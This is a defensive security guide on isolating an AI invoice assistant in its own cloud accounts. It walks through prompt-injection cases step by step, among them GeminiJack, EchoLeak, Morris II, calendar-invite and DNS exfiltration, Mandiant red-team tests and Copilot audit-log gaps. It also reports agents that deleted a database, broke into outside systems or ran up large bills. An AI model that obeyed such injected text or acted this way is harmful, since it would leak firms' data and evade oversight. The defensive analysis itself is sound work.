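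An index also preserves the attacker's text. A malicious invoice that the assistant reads once gives the attacker one chance to hijack the assistant, but an indexed invoice can turn up whenever someone asks a question that resembles its text, and the attacker can word it to match common questions. The Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, warns that injections stored this way can persist across users' sessions and affect other applications, according to Help Net Security.

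The wholesaler could remove sensitive details, such as bank details, before indexing. It could replace each supplier's account number with a code, such as "supplier 0417", and let the finance system look up the real number when it pays. The assistant's copy would then contain no account numbers to leak, and a hijacked assistant could not send a payment to a new account. Redaction works less well on ordinary prose. A letter about "the head of personnel's salary" contains no name, but everyone at the firm knows whose salary it is.

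The other option is to leave the data where it is and query it when needed. Google Cloud's *Introduction to connectors and data stores* calls this federation, as opposed to ingestion into an index. According to *Gemini Enterprise*, a configuration guide on Google's developer forum, federation gives current results, but it is slower than an index and doesn't blend results from different sources.

Querying a database on demand can still expose a lot of data. AWS's *Sync your structured data store with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base* describes a service that copies only a database's metadata, such as table names, and translates users' prompts into database queries. The records stay in the database, but an attacker who influences the prompt may influence the query, which can return anything the database login can read. The fixed-query service described earlier is safer because a programmer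 wrote the query and the assistant supplies only an invoice number.

| Method | What a hijacked assistant can read | How stale the data gets |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy in an index | All 5,000 invoices, as fast as it can search | Out of date until the next sync |
| Redacted copy in an index | All 5,000 invoices, without the details that redaction caught | Out of date until the next redaction and sync |
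| Fixed query on demand | One invoice per call, up to 60 an hour with the limit suggested earlier | Current when read |

Even with a fixed query, each answer puts a small copy of the business data into the conversation. If the agent saves its conversations in long-term memory, the invoices gradually accumulate in the AI account. The wholesaler should start a new conversation for each invoice and save nothing from the old one.

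The fixed query is the best choice for drafting payments, because paying against an out-of-date record costs money. A redacted index is a reasonable compromise for staff who need to search old invoices. A full copy is best kept for material whose loss would do the firm little harm, such as product catalogues.

### Traffic to the internet

The invoice assistant needs a model, the invoices and somewhere to save its drafts. All of these are on AWS, so the wholesaler can block the AI account's internet access altogether. Many other agents need some internet access, such as a coding agent that has to download software packages. For these agents, administrators often use an *egress allow-list*, a list of outside sites that the agent may contact. The network blocks everything else.

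A firewall usually enforces the list by reading the site's name at the start of each connection. Encryption hides most of the rest. The firewall can detect that an agent is contacting GitHub, a site where programmers store code, but not whose account it is using or whether it is downloading or uploading. This is a serious weakness because many useful sites accept uploads from anyone who opens an account.

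Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, exploited this weakness in a test it reported in 2026. The target was an internal assistant that managed a company's code repositories and the pipelines that deploy its software. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, the testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test, then gave it an access token for an outside GitHub repository they controlled. GitHub was an approved site. The assistant pushed sensitive internal code to the testers' repository.

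The company could not have prevented this by limiting where its own GitHub credentials could write, because the testers supplied the credential for the outside repository. In the demonstration mentioned at the start, the coding assistant also leaked AWS key data to an approved destination. Help Net Security reports that the receiving service was on the default allow-list of Antigravity, Google's coding tool.

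S3, AWS's storage service, creates the same difficulty for the wholesaler. The assistant has to contact S3 to read invoices, and the attacker can own an S3 bucket too. The SCP described earlier, which blocks writes to buckets outside the organisation, may not stop the theft. If the injected text includes a key to the attacker's AWS account and the assistant can run code, it can make requests under the attacker's identity, and the wholesaler's SCPs don't apply to those requests.

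The wholesaler can block such a request by giving the AI account's network a private connection to S3, with a policy that allows only the organisation's identities and buckets. This works only if the network has no other route to S3. If the assistant can call only a few fixed tools and can't run code, it has no way to use the attacker's key.

A company can protect its code in a similar way by running a separate program that holds the company's GitHub token and pushes only to listed repositories. The agent would send its changes to that program, and the network would block any direct connection from the agent to GitHub.

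An agent can leak data even when uploads are blocked, because a request to download something also sends information. If the important details of an invoice take up 200 characters and a web address has room for 2,000, an agent could fit ten invoices in each address and send all 5,000 invoices in 500 requests. An allow-list of sites prevents this unless the attacker controls an approved site or can get one to pass the data on, as in EchoLeak.

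Even looking up a site's name can leak data. Before a computer connects to a site, it looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). If an attacker owns a domain, a lookup for a longer name ending in that domain can carry data in the extra text to the attacker's server, even if the firewall would block a connection to it. The company therefore has to filter lookups as well as connections.

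Email is another permitted route. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a test in which a flaw in an application's access controls let the testers plant a prompt in another user's profile. Every time that user logged in, the application's AI agent emailed private data to the testers. The invoice assistant doesn't need to send email, so the wholesaler should not give it an email tool. Without email or internet access, the assistant lacks the direct outside channel that the lethal trifecta requires.

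In 2026, Google and OpenAI each disclosed that a misconfigured test environment had let a model break into real systems on the internet. In Google's case, the model broke into three companies' systems, according to the newsletter article *The Tireless Threat*. In OpenAI's, it broke into a website, according to the software vendor Hexnode. The wholesaler should therefore test its own isolation by running a program in the AI account that tries to contact an outside server, and repeat the test whenever the network changes.

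### Results that return to the business

The assistant can't make payments, but the finance system, which can, collects the assistant's drafts from the AI account. If the finance system accepts those drafts without checking them, a malicious invoice can still cause a false payment.

The drafts may also go to another agent, such as the wholesaler's agent that matches invoices to orders. If the matching agent reads the assistant's notes, it may follow instructions that came from an invoice it never saw. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on this kind of spread, including a study in which a hijacked agent passed malicious instructions to others through their ordinary messages. Shared memory adds to the danger, because another agent may act on a stored instruction much later.

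An injection can copy itself. Help Net Security describes Morris II, a demonstration by researchers in which an email containing a malicious prompt entered a searchable database through an AI email assistant. The assistant then wrote new emails that contained the same prompt and sensitive information. Any recipient with a similar assistant could have spread the prompt further.

The wholesaler can make this much harder by requiring a fixed format. The finance system would accept a supplier code, an invoice number, an amount, a currency and a due date, and ordinary code would reject anything else. If the code also limits the length and characters of each field, an attacker has almost no room for instructions. A "notes" field would bring the problem back, so the software should never pass one to another agent.

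A fixed format doesn't make the contents true, since £48,000 is as valid an amount as £4,800. The receiving software also has to enforce the format properly. Mandiant found SQL injection vulnerabilities in several AI applications, including a chatbot that looked up order numbers, and its testers retrieved records from the order management system.

The next check, *validation*, compares each draft with records the assistant can't change. If the firm ordered packaging for £4,800, the finance system can refuse to pay £48,000 for it. But some bills, such as those for electricity or legal advice, may have no order to compare. Companies also tend to allow small differences. With a tolerance of 2%, a dishonest supplier could use hidden instructions to add £96 to each £4,800 invoice. Over 50 invoices a year, that would add up to £4,800 without failing a check. Jing and colleagues similarly point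 out that an agent's tool calls can each look harmless even when the whole sequence is harmful. The finance system should therefore also check each supplier's total over time.

Validation can't check a draft that the assistant never produces. A supplier might use hidden instructions to make the assistant skip a competitor's invoices, so that the competitor goes unpaid and stops delivering. The finance system can catch this by comparing the number of invoices received with the number of drafts.

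Checks also have to cover every route the output can take. In another of Mandiant's tests, a customer's chatbot removed malicious web code from its normal replies. When the testers asked it to summarise the application's log, which contained the same code, it loaded the code into an automated browser. This gave the testers access to other cloud resources the application used.

The last check is approval by a person, which the Center for Internet Security recommends before an AI system runs code or does anything involving sensitive data. If the wholesaler receives 5,000 invoices a year, or about 20 per working day, reviewing them all at two minutes each would take 40 minutes a day, which many firms could manage. The reviewer has to compare the draft with the order and the original invoice, not with the assistant's summary.

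A reviewer who looks at the original may still miss the attack. Mandiant's testers once hid instructions in an image displayed at one pixel by one pixel. The model read them, but a person could not see them. Someone reviewing an invoice like that could notice a wrong amount but would have no reason to suspect the assistant's other drafts.

The wholesaler could save time by reviewing only payments above £1,000, but an attacker who learned the limit would stay below it. Randomly checking some smaller payments would help. If the reviewer checks 10% of the smaller drafts and an attacker needs 20 false ones to succeed, the reviewer has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of seeing at least one, but must still recognise it as false.

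The fixed format and validation cost little to run once built, so the wholesaler should apply them to every draft. Staff can then concentrate on the cases that software can't settle, such as bills with no order, new suppliers and changed bank details.

### Office and sales software

Many companies connect AI assistants directly to office or sales software, such as Google Workspace or Salesforce. The vendor stores that software's data outside the companies' cloud accounts, so their SCPs and RCPs don't control who can read it. AWS's *Knowledge bases for Amazon Bedrock* explains that a company can connect Salesforce to a knowledge base using credentials stored in AWS Secrets Manager. Salesforce permissions then determine what those credentials can read. If an administrator supplies a login that can read every customer's record, the next sync may copy them all into the AI account.

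Some connections also allow changes. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes*, customers can connect automated workflows to Microsoft Teams, Notion and Salesforce to search data and carry out actions there.

In June 2025, the security company Noma Security found a flaw in Gemini Enterprise that shows how little cloud accounts matter in this arrangement. Noma called it GeminiJack. Paganini (2025), in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, quotes Noma's description of the attack:

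1. The attacker shares a document, or sends an email or calendar invitation, containing hidden instructions. These tell the AI system to search for terms such as "acquisition" and put the results in the web address of an image.
2. An employee searches for something routine, such as budget plans, and the search retrieves the attacker's document.
3. Gemini follows the instructions and searches all the Workspace data that it has permission to access.
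4. Gemini includes the image in its answer. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and in doing so sends the results to the attacker's server.

The attack closely resembles EchoLeak. Moving Gemini Enterprise to a separate Google Cloud project would not have stopped it, because the private data was in Workspace and the stolen data left from the employee's browser. The list of connected data sources was the more important boundary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* quotes Noma's researchers as explaining that an administrator chose the sources in advance and the system could then use them for every query. If a company had connected only its product manuals, the attack could have exposed little.

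Paganini writes that a single injection could have taken years of emails and whole document collections. One model answer can hold far less, so the claim is better read as describing what Gemini could search. An attacker would probably have needed many searches to take it all.

Noma reported the flaw the day it found it and worked with Google to resolve it by November 2025, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and a related product, Vertex AI Search, work with their retrieval and indexing systems. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google also fully separated the two products, which no longer share model workflows or retrieval functions.

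This looks like the provider applying the principle behind separate accounts inside its own systems, but it is weak evidence that separation stopped the attack. Levi, who leads Noma's security research, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details of its fix. Noma did not know whether Google had cleaned the incoming content, changed how its software interpreted that content or restructured the retrieval system. Separating the products also doesn't remove the risk from Gemini Enterprise if it still reads shared documents and private files for the same employee.

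A later attack on Gemini sent data out through Google Calendar itself and needed no outside web address, so an egress allow-list would not have helped. Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (January 2026) described how researchers put instructions in a calendar invitation. When the recipient asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini created an event that the attacker could read, with private calendar data in its description.

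The wholesaler should therefore treat each connection to outside software as it would a role in a data account. It could connect the assistant to a separate mailbox that receives only invoices, rather than to the finance team's full email. In Salesforce, it could give the assistant a read-only login limited to the records it needs. Passing on the user's identity also helps, within the limits described earlier. Where the software allows it, an administrator should also stop the assistant's answers from loading outside images and prevent the assistant from creating events that outsiders can see. If the vendor offers no way to limit its assistant, the wholesaler can at least keep payroll files out of the software the assistant searches.

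## Recording everything the AI system touches

Permission checks allow the wholesaler's invoice assistant the same actions whether or not someone has hijacked it, so the wholesaler needs records to find out what a hijacked assistant did with its access. On AWS, most of the useful logging is off by default.

### Five layers of records

| Layer | Where AWS records it | On by default? | What the record leaves out |
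|---|---|---|---|
| Text in and out of the model | Bedrock model invocation logging | No | Calls made through some Bedrock addresses |
| Tool calls and their arguments | AgentCore Gateway logs, CloudTrail data events | No | CloudTrail omits the arguments |
| Cloud requests, such as assuming a role | CloudTrail management events | Yes, for 90 days | Reads of individual files |
| Reads of files and database rows | CloudTrail data events | No | Queries from a direct database login |
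| Network connections | VPC Flow Logs, DNS query logs | No | The content of the traffic |

CloudTrail's *management events* are mostly requests that create, change or delete resources, while its *data events* are operations on what the resources contain. AWS's *Logging data events* says that CloudTrail doesn't record data events by default and charges extra for them. A wholesaler with the default settings could therefore see that someone had changed the invoice bucket's policy, but not that someone had read every invoice in it. AWS's *WKLD.07* recommends recording data events for any bucket that holds sensitive or business-critical files.

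According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, the main calls to a model count as management events, so a new account already has a record of which role called a model and when. Recording the text of prompts and responses requires model invocation logging. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* warns that this logging covers only calls made through the bedrock-runtime address. Bedrock offers some of the same interfaces at a second address, bedrock-mantle, and the text of calls made there is not logged.

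Each log entry holds up to 100 KB of text. Larger inputs and images have to go to an S3 bucket, which requires a further setting. An agent resends its whole conversation at every step, so a long task can exceed the limit. A company that sends its logs only to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, could then lose the input that contained the attack. Mandiant's one-pixel image shows why an investigator might want logged images.

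For tool calls, CloudTrail can record that an agent called AgentCore Gateway, but AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events* notes that CloudTrail removes the contents of the requests and responses. The gateway also produces its own logs once the customer creates a destination for them. A tool call's arguments are often easiest to find in the invocation log, because the model's output contains each tool request and its next input contains the result.

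CloudTrail can record operations on items in DynamoDB and queries sent to Amazon's relational databases through the RDS Data API. If a program logs in to a database directly, only the database's own audit log can record what the program read.

Google Cloud and Azure have similar defaults. Google Cloud always records administrative changes, but for most services it records data reads only after the customer turns this on. Azure services generally keep no detailed logs until the customer chooses where to send them. For an example customer service chatbot, Microsoft recommends saving all inputs and outputs in its Azure Monitor service.

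### One invoice through the layers

These records are much more useful if an investigator can tell which entries belong to the same task. On AWS, the role session name can provide most of the information needed for this. For example, it could identify job 7731, in which the finance system drafts a payment for one invoice.

1. A small program outside the agent opens a session of the assistant's role, names it "job-7731" and gives the agent only that session's credentials. CloudTrail records the request.
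2. The agent's software sends the task to the model. The invocation log stores the text and the caller, which ends in "invoice-assistant/job-7731".
3. The model asks for a tool called "read invoice" and supplies a file name. The same log stores this request as part of the model's output.
4. The software reads the file from the invoice account. CloudTrail records the file's name and the same role and session. If both accounts record data events, each gets an entry, and AWS gives the two entries a shared event ID.
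5. VPC Flow Logs record a connection to S3, with its time, network addresses and size. They don't contain the session name, so the investigator has to match the time and address.
6. The model returns the draft and the software saves it in the AI account, which produces another data event.

A search for "job-7731" then finds the job's records in every layer except the network. A program outside the agent should open the session, because a hijacked agent that could choose its own session names could make its work look like another job's. It could also falsify the optional labels on its model calls, which are the only part of an invocation record that AWS doesn't fill in itself.

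Now suppose the wholesaler lets the assistant list the invoice bucket to look up a supplier's earlier bills, and leaves its private connection to S3 open to any bucket. A search of the data events shows that job 7731 read 312 invoices instead of one.

The investigator can find the document that carried the instruction by reading the job's invocation records in order until the first response unrelated to drafting a payment. The most likely source is whatever entered the conversation just before that response. In this case it is the original invoice, which contains a paragraph telling the assistant to copy the supplier's competitors' bills. The investigator can then search other jobs for the same paragraph. If the assistant has long-term memory, the instruction may have arrived weeks earlier in a different job, so the wholesaler should keep invocation records for at least as long as the assistant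 keeps memories.

The data events list all 312 files, but it is harder to work out which files left. If the agent uploaded them with the attacker's own AWS key, the wholesaler's ordinary CloudTrail records don't include the upload. CloudTrail can record requests that pass through a private connection, as *network activity events*, but these are off by default too. Without them, the investigator has only the flow logs. If the logs show 9 MB going to S3 and the 312 files total 9 MB, the wholesaler should assume that the attacker has all of them. Even if the logs show less, the attacker may have every file, because the agent could have compressed them first.

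### Protecting the records

A hijacked agent can hide what it did if it can delete log entries, and mislead investigators if it can add them. AWS compares giving an agent this access to letting employees edit their own audit logs. In AWS's reference layout, CloudTrail writes the records to the Log Archive account, so neither the agent nor the AI account's staff need any permissions there.

AWS delivers invocation records only to a destination in the same account and region as the model calls, so the wholesaler has to copy them to the Log Archive account, for example with S3 replication. Someone with enough access in the AI account could delete a record before it is copied, or turn off the logging. An SCP can block both actions for everyone except the log administrators.

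Logs that the agent's own software writes are less trustworthy. If an attacker can make the agent run code, that code may be able to write false entries, and copying the logs to another account won't correct them. The wholesaler should check these logs against the records that AWS makes of the same requests.

Even when the logs are in a separate account, an administrator or an attacker with stolen administrator credentials could alter them. AWS offers two protections against this.

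The first is *write-once storage*, which S3 calls Object Lock. The wholesaler sets a retention period, such as one year. In the stricter of the two modes, not even the account's most powerful user can delete a stored version of a file or shorten its retention during that period. Someone can still save a new file under the same name, but S3 keeps the original version.

The second is a *signed digest*. When a customer turns on CloudTrail's integrity checks, it works like this:

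1. For each log file, CloudTrail calculates a *hash*, a short code that changes if even one character of the file changes.
2. Every hour, it lists the hashes of that hour's log files in a digest file, together with the hash of the previous digest.
3. AWS signs the digest with a private key that the customer never holds.

If someone edits the 10 a.m. log to remove the 312 reads, its hash no longer matches the one in the digest. If they delete the log, the digest lists a file that doesn't exist. If they also delete the digest, the 11 a.m. digest still refers to it, and they can't sign a replacement without AWS's key.

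Digests reveal tampering but don't prevent it, so a company should use them with write-once storage. Digests cover only CloudTrail's files, so the wholesaler has to rely on the write-once copy for invocation records. Neither protection helps if AWS never recorded an event.

### Which agent acted, and for whom

A CloudTrail entry identifies the role that was used, which identifies the agent only if no other agent shares that role. If the invoice and personnel assistants share a role called "ai-tools", an entry showing that "ai-tools" read a salary file doesn't establish which assistant was hijacked. The separate identities described earlier mostly solve this problem. AWS recommends putting the agent's name in the role's name as well as in a tag, because CloudTrail shows such tags mainly for management events, and a search by tag alone could miss the file reads.

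Services that act for several agents hide the original caller again. For example, a data account may record every agent's requests under the single role that AgentCore Gateway uses. A code interpreter also hides the caller. The default permissions that Unit 42 found would have let the invoice assistant run a program in the personnel assistant's interpreter. If that program read a personnel file, CloudTrail would attribute the read to the interpreter's role, and the personnel assistant would look responsible.

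CloudTrail can record use of the interpreter as a separate type of data event. With that turned on, the investigator can see which role used it just before the read. But two agents using the same interpreter in the same minute would still be hard to tell apart, so it is simpler to give each agent its own interpreter with its own role.

When one agent hands work to another through AgentCore, each runs in its own session, and the role names don't link the two sessions. AWS recommends including an identifier in the messages between agents. The wholesaler could use the job number, which the finance system already generates.

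The role also doesn't identify the employee an agent was serving. When the personnel assistant looks up a holiday balance, the payroll service should record the employee named in the signed token along with the assistant's role. Otherwise an investigator who finds 400 lookups can't tell whether one person made them all or each employee checked their own balance.

### Gaps in Copilot's audit log

A company can turn on the right logs and still have gaps, because it depends on the provider to write the entries. In July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without recording the file's name in the audit log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he only had to ask Copilot not to link to the file. He noticed the fault by chance while testing his own product, so employees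 may have triggered it without meaning to.

Microsoft rated the fault "important" and told Korman it would finish the fix on 17 August 2025. It also said it had no plans to inform customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested the fix by asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it. This time, the audit record included the files Copilot had used. The test was a single prompt, but Microsoft's severity rating and fix support Korman's account of the fault. For activity before 18 August 2025, a company can't treat a file's absence from the log as evidence that Copilot never opened it.

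Korman points out that Copilot's reads appear in the log as Copilot interactions, not as ordinary file access by the employee. When the interaction record omitted the file, no ordinary file-access entry showed the read either. The wholesaler's design is better in this respect because CloudTrail records a read from S3 regardless of what the assistant puts in its answer.

A second gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the audit log omitted four kinds of change to an agent, including changes to who could use it and whether it recorded conversations. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its sign-in requirement, switched off its conversation log and questioned it anonymously without leaving a record. Microsoft fixed the logging of all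 four changes by October. By November, two of them no longer appeared reliably in the log, and in March 2026 Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the problem.

Datadog found these gaps by making the changes itself and then looking for the log entries. Any company can do the same. The wholesaler could put a harmless file in the invoice bucket, have the assistant read it every week, and set up an alarm that goes off if the matching entries don't appear in the Log Archive account.

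### Detection and delay

Logging doesn't stop an attack. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds, and a perfect log would only have recorded the loss. Logs also don't show intent. If a hijacked assistant adds £96 to a £4,800 bill, the entries look the same as those for an honest mistake.

Records can help limit a slower attack, but they arrive late. In an experiment described in the newsletter tl;dr sec, Jesse Griggs of the security company Red Canary built a program that watched CloudTrail for signs of an attack on S3 files and automatically blocked the user responsible. Its main limitation was that the records took about six minutes to arrive, close to the roughly five minutes given in AWS's documentation.

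The number of files an attacker can read before the response takes effect is roughly:

files exposed = reads per minute × (delay before the record arrives + time to respond)

Suppose a hijacked assistant can read ten invoices a second directly from the bucket, or 60 an hour through the fixed-query service. Suppose also that log records take six minutes to arrive.

| Access | Automatic response, immediately after the record arrives | A person responds 30 minutes later |
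|---|---|---|
| Direct reads, 10 a second | 3,600 invoices | All 5,000 |
| Fixed-query service, 60 an hour | 6 invoices | 36 invoices |

The rate limit matters far more than the speed of the response, because without it most of the invoices are lost even when the response is automatic. But real attacks aren't always so fast. The security company Mitiga reports that an AI agent carried out more than 17,000 recorded actions over a weekend inside the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. That is about six actions a minute, averaged over 48 hours. If records took six minutes to arrive, the agent would have carried out about 35 actions before the first one appeared. If the software had recognised the attack, an automatic response could have stopped most of it.

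Recognising an attack usually requires a *baseline*, a description of the agent's normal behaviour. In September 2026, the AWS and SANS Institute specialists advised companies to monitor their riskiest agents first and collect at least 30 days of data before adjusting the detection rules, according to Help Net Security. They warn that rules designed for people don't suit agents. For instance, a coding agent that starts many processes at once can set off an alarm while working normally. CloudTrail's tool for spotting unusual activity uses the previous 28 days. At the RSAC 2026 security conference, no vendor had announced a ready-made baseline for agents, according to VentureBeat.

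The riskiest agents therefore run for a month before anyone has adjusted the alarms for them. At 5,000 invoices a year, the wholesaler's assistant would process about 410 in that time. If one of those invoices hijacked the assistant, the baseline might include the attack as normal behaviour. A new model or a new set of tools can also make the old baseline wrong. AWS's *Agentic security* recommends baselines that adapt as the agent changes, but a patient attacker could exploit this by stealing a little more each week.

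An agent with one fixed job needs a baseline much less. A job that handles one invoice should read only that invoice, so from the first day the wholesaler can set an alarm for a second read. A general office assistant has no such obvious limit, so the 30-day advice is reasonable for it as long as its permissions are tight in the meantime.

Once a rule detects an attack, the specialists recommend containing it in four places at once:

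- revoke the agent's credentials and suspend its sessions
- block its egress
- disable its tools and preserve its current state for investigators
- restrict access to the data and record more detail

They want this to happen automatically when an agent crosses a set threshold. Revoking credentials across accounts takes care because a Deny on the agent's original role doesn't affect a role it has already assumed in a data account. The response software has to block the assumed role too, which is easier to arrange if the data team has written and tested the response in advance.

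An attacker who knows the threshold could also exploit automatic containment by sending an invoice designed to trigger it, which would stop the wholesaler from paying anyone. The wholesaler can accept this risk because its staff can process bills by hand for a day. For an agent that customers depend on at all hours, a company might automatically block only the affected session and let a person decide whether to shut down the whole agent. AWS likewise distinguishes behaviour that software should contain immediately from behaviour that needs human judgment.

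### What the records cost and contain

Recording file reads is cheap. At AWS's list price of $0.10 per 100,000 data events, 50 million reads a month cost:

50,000,000 ÷ 100,000 × $0.10 = $50

Storage and searching cost extra. AWS also charges for each additional copy of a data event, so recording the same reads in both the AI account and the data account brings the bill to about $100. AWS's five-minute summaries of all 50 million events cost another $15. A company could save money by recording only its most sensitive buckets, but few would need to at these prices.

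Logging the text of the conversations can cost more, because the log stores the whole conversation so far at each step. If each step adds 5 KB and a task takes 20 steps, the logged inputs total 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,050 KB, although the final conversation is only 100 KB long. If each of the wholesaler's 400 employees gave an office assistant 20 such tasks a day, 21 days a month, the 168,000 tasks would produce about 176 GB of text a month. At $0.50 per gigabyte, the rate AWS uses for CloudWatch in its pricing examples, collecting that text would cost about $88 a month before storage.

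The invocation log's contents are a bigger problem than its price. The log contains every invoice the assistant has read, and AWS requires the first copy to be in the AI account. After a year, the log bucket there could hold the text of all 5,000 invoices. If the assistant's role can read any bucket in the account, a hijacked assistant can take the invoices from the log, bypassing the fixed-query service and its hourly limit. The role should have no access to the log bucket or its encryption key, and the wholesaler should delete the original records soon after copying them. AWS also recommends scanning stored prompts and conversations for sensitive data.

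A company has to decide how much of this text to keep. Removing names and account numbers makes a leak less harmful, but can also remove details an investigator needs. If an employee's personal details end up in write-once storage, nobody can delete them until the lock expires. The wholesaler might lock the full text for only 90 days and its CloudTrail records, which mostly contain role and file names, for a year. It would then have to limit the assistant's memory to 90 days too.

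Records can also matter in lawsuits. Office 365 for IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that a log of the files Copilot opened for an employee could lead the other side to demand those files, even if Copilot opened them only briefly.

Finally, a log of everything a model read includes the attacker's instructions, word for word. This becomes dangerous when a company uses another AI system to search the log. AI can speed up an investigation. Mitiga says Hugging Face's team used AI agents to reconstruct the attack in hours, when such work used to take days. But an injected paragraph could include instructions for the investigating agent to ignore job 7731 or send the log to an outside address.

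The investigating agent has to read both sensitive records and untrusted text, so it should have no way to send data out or change anything. The wholesaler could run it in a separate account, with read access to a copy of the relevant records and no internet connection. This prevents theft, but the untrusted text could still cause the agent to write a false report. Ordinary code should therefore do the counting, for example by listing every job that read more than one invoice, and a person should check any job on that list that the agent calls harmless.

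## Costs, lost usefulness and finer-grained alternatives

Recording the invoice assistant's file reads costs the wholesaler almost nothing. The rest of the design costs more, mostly for staff time. AWS doesn't charge for an account itself, but each one needs its own network connections, usage limits, policies and reviews.

### What a small firm and a large one pay

The prices and hours in this example are assumptions, and a company should replace them with its own. Suppose the wholesaler puts the invoice assistant in an account with no internet access. The assistant's software needs private connections to four AWS services, each in two data centres so that one failure doesn't stop payments. If each connection costs $0.01 an hour in each data centre, a 730-hour month costs:

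4 × 2 × 730 × $0.01 = $58.40

That is about $701 a year, and every further AI account with the same connections adds as much again.

Moving the invoices is much cheaper. Providers set transfer prices mainly by distance and route, so crossing an account boundary within one region adds no fee of its own. In the earlier example, 312 invoices took up 9 MB. At that file size, all 5,000 invoices come to about 144 MB, which would cost less than a cent to move at $0.01 per gigabyte. Transfer prices matter more to a company that copies large datasets between regions. At $0.02 per gigabyte, copying 50 terabytes a month would cost $1,000 a month.

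Suppose an engineer's time costs $70 an hour. The wholesaler needs 40 hours to set up the account and three hours a month to maintain policies and review access. A large company with 40 AI accounts spends 200 hours on a shared template, four hours fitting it to each account, and 1.5 hours a month on each account after that.

| | Wholesaler, one AI account | Large company, 40 AI accounts |
|---|---|---|
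| Set-up | $2,800 | $25,200 |
| Policies and access reviews, per year | $2,520 | $50,400 |
| Private connections, per year | $701 | $28,032 |
| First-year total | $6,021 | $103,632 |
| First-year total per account | $6,021 | $2,591 |

Staff time makes up 88% of the wholesaler's bill, so the total depends heavily on who does the work. If the firm has no cloud engineer and pays a consultant $200 an hour, the first year costs $15,901. The large company pays less per account because of its template, but a mistake in that template can open both sides of a boundary at once.

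The large company could also save on connections by having its AI accounts share one set of them. It would then have to join the AI accounts' networks, which carries the risks described earlier, and it should at least keep the data accounts' networks separate.

Each account also has its own *quotas*, the provider's limits on how much of a service it may use. A new account may start with low quotas, so the wholesaler should request increases before the assistant goes live. One account can't use another's spare quota. If two accounts can each send 100 requests a minute to a model, a system in one account that needs 150 will fail even when the other account is idle.

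### A $50,000 loop

Separate quotas also help, because an agent can use up only its own account's quota. Help Net Security reports a Mandiant case in which a company's accounting agent got stuck in a loop, with no attacker involved. In less than an hour, the agent made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other software, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

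On AWS, a budget alert would probably have arrived hours after the money was spent. A customer can set a budget that sends a warning or automatically attaches a policy, for example one that stops the account from creating more resources. But AWS updates budget data at most three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours after the previous update, and sends alerts on the same schedule. A policy against creating resources also wouldn't stop an agent from calling a service that is already running. Help Net Security doesn't name the cloud provider in Mandiant's case, and the delay may differ with other providers.

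Budgets work better against slow waste. If an agent wastes $20 an hour and the alert arrives after 12 hours, the company has lost $240.

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes two more surprise bills. In one, attackers took permanent access keys from a three-person agency's server and ran up $14,000 of model use in a day. The agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Its chatbot needed only a cheap model, but the keys gave access to every model on Bedrock.

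In the other, an operator gave an agent full AWS access and asked it to scan a hobbyists' network. The agent rented five large servers, then repeatedly applied its own template and duplicated everything. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have run the scan.

InfoQ recommends a dedicated account for each agent workload, so that an SCP can block large servers and unneeded models without affecting other systems. It says such controls would have blocked the requests in both incidents. This is convincing for the large servers, but a thief with the agency's keys could still have run up a bill on the one cheap model that the chatbot was allowed to use. An SCP might not have helped with the accounting agent either, if the agent's job required the calls it was repeating.

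To stop a loop of permitted calls, a company has to count them as they happen. A small program between the agent and the service could refuse any job's 201st call, which would limit the loss to about $667 per job at the accounting agent's average price. A quota of 60 calls a minute would still allow spending of $12,000 an hour. An alarm based on CloudTrail records that arrive after six minutes would go off after the loop had spent about $5,000.

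A separate account makes the source of the spending obvious because its charges appear under its own account number, but the company still has to pay them. The separate quota might have kept the business transactions running, but only if the agent had disrupted them by using up a shared limit. Help Net Security doesn't report what caused the disruption.

### Questions the assistant can't answer

If the wholesaler's sales manager asks the invoice assistant which customers complained last month and owe the firm money, the assistant can't answer because it has access only to suppliers' invoices. The wholesaler could add a fixed query that returns a customer's unpaid balance, but somebody has to write it, and every new query adds to what a hijacked assistant can read.

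The staff time lost to looking up data by hand can cost more than the separate account. Suppose staff ask the assistant 200 questions a week, and 30 of them need data it still can't reach after the firm has added its most useful queries. If each manual lookup takes 10 minutes, staff lose five hours a week. At $30 an hour, that comes to $7,800 a year, which is more than the total first-year bill for the account.

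A narrow role in a shared account would cause the same loss, because the assistant can't answer without the missing permission. Adding a permission takes longer with separate accounts, since two teams may have to agree on it. That delay gives the data team a chance to refuse a bad request, but it also tempts staff to find another route, as in the NordLayer case, where an employee used an access token to get around a restricted connection.

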